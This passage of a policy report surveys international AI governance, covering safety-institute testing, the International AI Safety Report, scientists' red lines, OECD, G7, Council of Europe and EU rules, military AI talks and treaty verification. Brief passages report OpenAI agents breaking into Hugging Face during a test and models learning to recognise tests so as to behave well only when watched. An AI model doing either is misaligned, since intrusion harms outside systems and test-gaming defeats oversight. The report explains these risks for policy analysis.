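The second exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, Korean, Farsi and Swahili. Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models to see whether they would help with crimes, reveal private information, reproduce protected works or let users get round their safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human graders and an AI model that graded the same answers did not always agree, and the AI grader's reliability also depended on the language.

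In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The institutes said they mainly wanted to improve their methods, not to rank the models.

A treaty would need both countries to test models in the same way. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors tested the same model for the ability to copy itself. If the Americans let it try each task ten times and the Chinese only once, the Americans might report a dangerous ability that the Chinese had not seen. Each side could then accuse the other of cheating when they had only used different settings.

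The exercises do not address whether a model should exist. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 38 times the MIRI draft's limit for new models, and had already released its weights.

### China's counterpart

China has no seat in the network. The founding members came from the countries that signed at Seoul, and they spoke of working among "key partners". Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, China presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its founders wanted it to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. It is less of a government testing laboratory than the British institute.

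The United States and China have not announced any joint tests of AI models. Contact between them seems to run mostly through individual researchers and conferences, such as the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The American institute has tested Chinese models, but as a competitor. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Even if such a finding is correct, it may not build trust, because Chinese experts had no part in designing the test. It would be easier to begin with a joint exercise on a subject that embarrasses neither country, such as how to count an agent's successful attempts.

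### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair, to try to build a shared understanding of the science. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contribute, and the writers have the final say over the content. China has nominated a panel member for both editions. The United States did so for the first, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, according to press reports at the time.

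The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report judged that systems at the time could not yet cause this, but that they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working for longer without help. It also said that models had become better at telling a test from real use. This could undermine the institutes' work, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The report noted that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

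That assessment dates from February. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed several of the behaviours the report raised concerns about. Engineers regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control as the report defines it. But a reader who relied on the February edition would now underestimate what AI agents can do.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Like the UN's scientific panel, it sets out what researchers know about risks and ways to reduce them, and leaves the choice to governments. This makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part.

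### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists who speak only for themselves have gone further. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from Tsinghua University and from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting Singapore Consensus lists research priorities in three groups: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. It does not call for a halt to anything, but it argues that even rivals gain from sharing some of this work, much as competing aircraft makers share information about safety.

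The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller and have produced bolder proposals. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed on several red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power without authorisation, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, participants urged states to prepare together for AI emergencies. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 asked for red lines that governments could verify.

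The Beijing red lines are closer to treaty terms than any summit declaration, but they would allow much that the MIRI draft forbids. They would let a company train a model of any size, provided that people approved each step and the model had none of the prohibited abilities. The signatories came because they already worried about catastrophic risk, so their agreement does not show that officials in Beijing or Washington would accept the same text.

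### Starting points for a treaty

Treaty negotiators would already have some of the wording they need. The Seoul ministers described evasion of human oversight precisely enough to test for it. China did not sign their statement, but Chinese scientists had accepted similar terms in Beijing ten weeks earlier. A treaty's technical body could also use the safety institutes' network's testing methods on the training runs it monitored, whether or not the institutes themselves could act as inspectors.

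Under the Seoul company commitments, a company's thresholds should align with international agreements to which its home government is a party. If the United States and China ratified a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI and Zhipu would already have promised to take account of it, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would not. But the treaty would also oblige both governments to enforce the cap at home, which would matter much more than a voluntary promise that several companies have weakened.

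The cap itself would have no precedent at the summits, where governments have never agreed on an amount of computation, or an ability, at which development must stop.

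## What do the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the EU require?

Unlike the summit texts, the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training computation. It allows developers to build general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but normally requires them to take extra precautions if they offer those models in Europe.

The EU's AI Act is the most binding of four efforts developed without China. The other three are a set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a code of conduct for companies from the G7, and a treaty from the Council of Europe. The United States endorsed the principles and the code and signed the treaty. It has no say in EU law, but American companies must follow the AI Act when they offer their models in the EU.

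### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI. Systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to challenge their results, and work safely, and somebody should be accountable for them. The text also recommends that governments invest in AI research and prepare workers for change, among other things, but it is not legally binding. A month after the OECD adopted it, the G20's leaders, including China's, welcomed a version of the principles at their summit in Osaka.

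In May 2024 the OECD added to its AI Principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. A company that built a superintelligence it could not switch off would be ignoring this provision. But the OECD asks for such safeguards only "as appropriate". China endorsed the G20 version of the principles in 2019, before this provision was added.

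The OECD's definition of AI has had more influence on law than its principles. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* lists this wording as an ancestor of later definitions. In November 2023 the OECD replaced that phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added content, such as text and images, to the possible outputs. The Council of Europe copied the new definition into its treaty. The EU also used most of it in the AI Act, as CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* had predicted.

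The American statutory definition, which Trump's order attached to the name "Super Intelligence", is closer to the 2019 wording. The difference could matter in a treaty on ASI. Scher and colleagues fear a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it, and a lawyer could argue that such a system falls outside the definition because it has no human-defined objectives. The 2023 wording avoids that argument, but it covers spam filters as well as ASI, so negotiators would still need something like the MIRI draft's limits on computation.

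### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 countries adopted their code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. It lists 11 voluntary actions. In February 2025 the OECD began to collect reports from companies on what they do about each action. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes a questionnaire on subjects such as risk identification, information security, governance and safety research. The OECD publishes the answers under each organisation's name.

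Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) named 13 companies that had committed to take part. Six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and seven were Japanese. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

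Fewer frontier developers took part than that total suggests. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that reported, but telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions also sent reports. The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire on 2 June 2026 and asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next review to report by 1 September.

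Companies all answer the same questionnaire, so their answers are easier to compare than the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, which each company writes in its own way. But the OECD does not certify the answers, and it warns on its reporting page that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A company could truthfully write that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a reader might still not learn how thorough the tests were.

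The questionnaire could help a treaty in a small way. The MIRI draft would require developers to report larger training runs in advance. They would need a standard form, and the G7's questions on security and risk could provide part of it. Negotiators would have to add questions about how much computation each run would use, and inspectors would have to check the answers.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

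The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, helped negotiate its Framework Convention on AI.

Each party to the Framework Convention must make sure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used an AI system to decide who received housing aid, a rejected applicant should be able to find out enough to contest the decision and complain to an authority. The government would also need measures to assess the system's risks, protect personal data and, where appropriate, require tests before its first use. Every party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of all the parties within two years. The Convention has no court or fines of its own.

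These duties apply in full to public bodies and to companies that work for them. For other companies, a government can choose between applying the Convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU said it would apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe (2024) accepted in its explanatory report that these measures could include voluntary ones. So a government could meet its duty regarding private AI laboratories without passing a law, although it must still address the risks.

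*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticised the treaty's scope as unclear. It argued that this problem is more serious because private companies do so much of the work on AI.

The exemptions are broad:

- National defence is entirely outside the Convention.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though other human rights law still covers those activities.
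- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Still not in force

By late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The Convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four still needed must come from a group of 15 signatories that includes Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty takes effect three to four months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four arrived in December 2026, it would not take effect before 1 April 2027.

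*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives two possible reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new legislation, which takes longer than a signing ceremony. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would start to interpret the treaty's loose wording once it was in force. The article also uses the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for such a text, which has the form of a binding treaty but so far mostly lets governments show what they support. Even before they ratify, international law obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

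China cannot join yet. It did not help negotiate the text, so it would need an invitation after the Convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to consent.

### Why a binding AI treaty does not limit capability

The Convention's duties concern how AI affects people. According to its explanatory report, the Convention does not aim to regulate AI technologies "as such". A government must consider whether to ban a use of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, such as a particular kind of surveillance, but it does not have to consider whether a model has become too capable to build.

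If a company trained a model far more capable than any other and kept it inside its own data centre, the Convention's research exemption would normally apply. If the company then sold the model to a police force, the Convention would cover how the police used it. Waiting until a model is used makes sense for a treaty about discrimination or privacy, where the harm comes from use, but Scher and colleagues expect ASI to be dangerous before anyone offers it for sale.

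Under the exception for risky testing, a government could reasonably argue that the Convention covers tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because such tests can interfere with human rights. The same argument could extend to a training run that might end in human extinction, since the right to life is a human right. But each party would decide whether to accept that reading, and nothing in the text requires it to stop the run.

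Parties must, "as appropriate", tell each other about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that appear in research. This duty applies even to research that is otherwise exempt. It is much vaguer than the US–China incident channel, but it would connect more countries.

The Convention's preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so its parties could in theory add a protocol on dangerous abilities. They could not easily extend it to military projects, which a treaty on ASI would have to cover, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence.

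### What EU law requires of the most capable models

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to document how they built the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists the dangers that EU oversight focuses on: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, violations of fundamental rights and loss of human control. The last of these means that EU law, unlike the Convention, directly addresses part of the worry about ASI. Developers of such models must:

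- test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

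These rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. OpenAI and DeepSeek have the same duties there as the French developer Mistral. Many companies would rather comply than lose European customers, which gives EU officials some influence over laboratories in California and Hangzhou. But the rules don't stop a company from training a model of any size for research or for customers elsewhere, and they don't apply if neither the model nor a product containing it reaches the EU market. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

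### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act's preamble also provides for outside experts to carry out tests and for restrictions on a model's availability (European Union, 2024).

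The Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify after August. The Commission has since sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. It has not announced a fine under these powers or an order to withdraw a model, so nobody knows how it would act against a company that refused to cooperate.

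The EU AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists will help assess models.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Most rules on high-risk uses, such as criminal investigations, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

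### Two thresholds, a factor of ten apart

The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A thousand-chip cluster that would reach the draft's limit in about 29 days would take about 290 days to reach the EU threshold.

| Computation for a new model | EU AI Act, if the model is on the EU market | MIRI draft |
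|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Normally no duties for general-purpose models | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Basic duties if the model counts as general-purpose | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Basic duties | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Basic duties and, normally, those for systemic risk | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall below the EU's presumption threshold, but the draft would bar anyone from training a new model of that size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above both thresholds.

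If the draft treaty took effect, developers could no longer train most of the new models that the EU would supervise for systemic risk. The treaty's technical body could still permit some larger training runs, and the Commission could still place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category. Existing models would remain under EU law as long as companies offered them in Europe.

The two numbers differ because they serve different purposes. The EU uses its threshold to select models for closer attention. If it is too high, some risky models get less scrutiny, but the Commission can correct that one model at a time. Scher and colleagues set their limit on training low because setting it too high could lead to enormous harm. That is reasonable for a ban, but it also makes the rule far more burdensome, since a company that reaches the draft's limit has to stop rather than do the extra testing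 and paperwork that the EU requires.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in a little over two years a model trained at the draft's limit could match one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The EU's presumption would not cover that model, so the Commission might have to lower its threshold or classify more models individually, unless the draft's limits on research slowed this progress.

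### What a treaty would add, and what it could borrow

EU law and the MIRI draft mostly cover different stages of a model's life. The draft would restrict training in the countries that joined it but largely wouldn't regulate the use of finished models. The EU regulates models once they reach its market and can require developers to reduce their risks, but a model that the Commission removed from that market could keep running in the United States. A treaty could prevent more dangerous models from being built while EU officials continued to supervise those already in use.

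Negotiators could also adopt the AI Act's rule of counting all the computation that has gone into a model. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training applies to each run separately, so a developer could start with a model at 10²⁴ FLOP and reach 10²⁵ with 90 runs at that limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but a cumulative limit would close this loophole without relying on their judgment.

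The EU's duty to report serious incidents could also be useful for the US–China incident channel, which Triolo argued would need domestic rules requiring companies to report. American and Chinese companies that offer models with systemic risk in Europe must already report such incidents to European officials. Washington and Beijing could ask their companies for the same information in the same form.

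### Where secrecy and research limits would cause strain

Neither the Convention nor the AI Act gives companies a right to train models as large as they like, so a state could obey the draft's cap and still keep its European commitments. Conflicts are more likely over what governments must disclose and whose rights they must protect.

The AI Act requires a developer's technical documentation to describe how it designed and trained its model. The draft treaty could make some of those methods banned research, which members must not publish. The AI Office could still read the documents in confidence, but its outside scientists might need the treaty body's permission to see them, and companies that build products on the model might receive less information than they do now. The public summary of training content should be easier to keep, because it describes data more than methods.

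States could probably also keep the Convention's promise to people affected by AI without disclosing training methods. A rejected applicant for housing aid needs to know which facts counted against her, but rarely how the model was trained. The explanatory report also permits limits on disclosure for reasons such as security.

Personal data would be harder to handle. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft would give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training data, and the body would share what it learned with the United States and China. If a French hospital trained a model on patients' records, the Convention would require France to have effective safeguards for those patients, and EU data protection law would impose further requirements. Inspectors could perhaps examine the data on site without copying it, but the draft also allows the technical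 body to request copies of the model, and models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

The draft's limit on retraining could also make an EU order harder to carry out. If the Commission found a dangerous flaw in an old model, it might require the developer to reduce the risk, and the developer might want to retrain the model. Under the draft, the developer would need approval for a run above 10²² FLOP and could not normally exceed 10²³. The upper limit is 1% of the EU's compute threshold and may be enough for many repairs. If it was not, the developer could still obey both sets of rules by restricting the model or taking it off the European market.

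The sharpest disagreement would probably be over the draft's limits on what researchers may teach and publish, and over its interviews with people who have left the field. The older European Convention on Human Rights requires members of the Council of Europe to protect free expression and privacy, and it would still bind them if they called the restrictions a matter of national security. If a Dutch professor challenged a ban on publishing a cheaper training method, the government would have to show that the ban had a basis in law and was necessary and proportionate. Its case would depend on the strength of the evidence of danger, which experts still dispute.

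## Which agreements cover military AI?

Armed forces use AI to find targets, steer drones, plan supplies and sort intelligence, but most international agreements on AI do not cover these uses. The UN's scientific panel and Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, as does China's WAICO, and the main European texts leave out defence. Governments address military AI separately because they want to protect military secrets and keep their freedom of action, and because a separate body of law already governs war. They have done so through talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, votes at the General Assembly, an American-led declaration and a series of summits. None of these has yet produced a binding agreement on AI.

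### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Once a soldier activates it, it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, so the soldier may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator makes the decisions, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

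International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already covers autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. It can be hard to tell who is a lawful target. A man with a rifle detected by a drone may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer guarding his animals. Governments disagree about whether the existing law is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The United States would rather clarify how the existing rules apply.

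The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

### The text agreed in September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a future agreement. The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026 but did not say whether the agreement should be binding.

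The experts first had to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described one as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained before the final version was adopted that a system counts if it is *capable* of working this way, whatever its designers intended. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if the army normally had an operator approve each shot.

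The definition also depends on who chooses the target. If officers send a missile after a particular column of tanks, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they send a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone chooses targets within a category, and the definition covers it.

The rest of the text covers humanitarian law, "control and human judgment", risk reduction, and accountability. The phrase "control and human judgment" combines two rival ideas. Many states wanted to require human control, while the United States has long preferred the term "human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launching a weapon that then acts alone.

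Governments weakened the text to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text did not create new legal duties, require constant human control or restrict research and development.

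### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations.

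On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. Experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

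Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were more critical and mostly blamed Russia for the weak result, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The decision moves the work from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but a state that dislikes the draft in 2028 can block it as easily as before.

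### What Washington and Beijing want

American diplomats praised the September text, especially its definition and its treatment of human judgment. They then asked for more time, more meetings and specialist subgroups to work out how existing humanitarian law applies. They also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. This would improve practice among states that already try to comply, but it would not prohibit any weapon that existing law permits.

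China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions are mature". In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing, head of its delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue security conference in Singapore, said China opposed developing or using lethal intelligent weapons without human control, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*.

The official Chinese definition makes this a smaller concession than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features:

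- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission
- nobody can stop them once they start
- they kill indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances or targets
- they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect

Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that hunted for tanks by itself but had a working off switch would not meet the description. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry the ICRC.

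China and the United States both accepted the experts' broader definition in September. The definition sets out which weapons the text covers but does not ban them. In the preparatory talks, China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate but did not say whether it should include treaty negotiations.

### Votes at the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so supporters of regulation can show there how many states agree with them. They have won every vote on autonomous weapons since the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

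| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Not reported | Against |
| AI in the military domain | First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
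| AI in nuclear command and communications | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |

The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York in 2025, Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against it, and had abstained when the committee approved the first resolution in 2023.

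The resolution on AI in the military domain is broader, covering uses such as intelligence and planning as well as weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it and the nuclear resolution as early attempts to understand what military AI could do.

Governments were more divided over the nuclear resolution, which demanded human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated. According to the UN, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, while China did not. The United States had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in its 2024 statement with China, so its vote does not mean it wants machines to make that decision. It may have objected to the resolution's scope, which includes command and communication systems as well as the final decision, or to the Assembly making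 any demands about nuclear forces.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and published its current text that November. It covers military AI in general. The states that endorse it say that they will, among other things:

- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
- review the legality of new weapons
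- train the people who use or approve AI systems
- test systems throughout their service life
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

More than 50 states have endorsed the Declaration, but China and Russia have not. The Declaration describes good practice and creates no new duties or prohibitions, which suits the American preference for relying on existing law. The first version called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November version does not.

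The Declaration could reduce accidents. If an image-recognition system began to mistake school buses for military lorries after a software update, an army that followed the Declaration would be more likely to catch the error in testing. But each government judges its own compliance, and outsiders have no right to see the test results.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which covers subjects such as human involvement and risk assessment in more detail.

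The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced 20 principles on 5 February 2026. They included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States and China both stayed out, as The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reported. (That article also counts China as absent from both earlier texts, although it had endorsed the one from The Hague.)

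Support fell as the texts became more concrete. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. Tension between the United States and Europe also made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but each fears being the only one to accept them. The United States and China, the two countries a superintelligence treaty would need most, did not endorse even a voluntary list of principles.

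### Using AI and developing it

These agreements mostly govern deployment, meaning which weapons an army may field, who approves an attack and how officers keep control. A superintelligence treaty would instead govern development by limiting what AI anyone may build.

Military AI agreements overlap a little with the subject of a superintelligence treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties to review a weapon's legality while they are still developing it. China is a party. The United States is not, but it conducts its own reviews. Reviewers assess whether using the weapon would be lawful, not whether the AI inside it has become too capable to control.

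Suppose a defence ministry trains a general-purpose model with 10²⁵ FLOP in its own data centre. The run would take about a month on ten thousand advanced chips. The ministry wants the model to summarise intelligence and draft plans, and has not connected it to any weapon.

The CCW text would not apply, because the model cannot attack anything. A ministry that followed the Political Declaration would test the model, train its users and make sure it could switch the model off, but it could build a model of any size. The REAIM principles would also set no limit on size. None of the General Assembly's resolutions caps training. The US–China understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions would matter only if the ministry let the model take part in such decisions.

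Several of these texts would become relevant if the ministry later used the model to control armed drones. But the ministry would already have built the model by then, and someone who fears that an ASI could escape during training or testing would consider that too late.

Under the MIRI draft, the same training run would normally be illegal from the start, since it is ten times the size of the largest new run allowed. The draft has no exemption for defence. It permits less intrusive checks at military data centres, but the limits on training still apply there.

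### Why a treaty could not leave out defence

A defence exemption would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence treaty, although such exemptions have made other AI agreements easier to conclude. A company that had to stop a training run could move the project to a military laboratory and continue under a defence contract. The danger that Scher and colleagues describe comes from what a system can do, so it would be the same whether a company or an army built it.

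Without the exemption, the treaty would cover some of governments' most secret work. To train a model with 10²³ FLOP, the Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's signature, and China's army would need an American inspector's. Both governments have so far avoided much smaller commitments, so this part of the treaty would probably be harder to agree on than its rules for companies.

The record in Geneva may overstate how hard a US–China agreement would be to reach. At the CCW, Russia or Israel can block a deal that the United States and China both want, but neither could veto a bilateral one. The two powers might also accept limits on their most advanced AI systems that they would never accept on their drones, if they came to believe that those systems endangered them both. States have given up whole classes of weapons before, as they did under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no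 exemption for armies.

The MIRI draft would also restrict battlefield AI less than many CCW members want. It would let armed forces keep using most of the AI they already have, including in autonomous weapons. Training a model to recognise tanks in a drone's camera images would probably take far less than 10²² FLOP, so it would need no approval. The United States and China could therefore negotiate limits on training without first settling their disagreements about autonomous weapons.

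## Could any existing body check compliance?

No existing body could check compliance with a treaty like the MIRI draft. Governments can find large data centres, but they cannot yet reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing, and small research projects may always be hard to detect. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors can enter sensitive sites but have no mandate over AI. Specialist AI bodies can test models or write reports, but none could send an inspector into an American or Chinese military data centre.

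### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to find out where AI chips are, what they compute and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. For chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirming that declared work is what its owner claims from confirming that there is no undeclared work. The working paper, mostly by researchers at the American institute RAND, had not been peer reviewed.

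Showing that a declaration is complete is harder than showing that it is accurate. A Chinese inspector could count every chip in a declared data centre in Texas without learning whether there was an undeclared one in Nevada.

### How fast a cluster could break the rules

The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI, so the speed of sixteen is:

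16 × 990 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

The table shows how long they and larger clusters would take to reach the draft's limits at full use.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
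| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours |

Chips rarely reach full speed in practice, but an H100 runs about twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that format and 50% utilization, and get the same times.

Cluster size alone is therefore a weak safeguard. Sixteen chips are too slow to be much use for training a forbidden new model. But their owner, who would not have to register them, could retrain an existing model past the draft's limit in just over ten weeks.

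Owners could also train a model together over the internet. Ten groups with sixteen chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if slow connections caused no delay. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but officials would have to detect it before they could enforce the rule.

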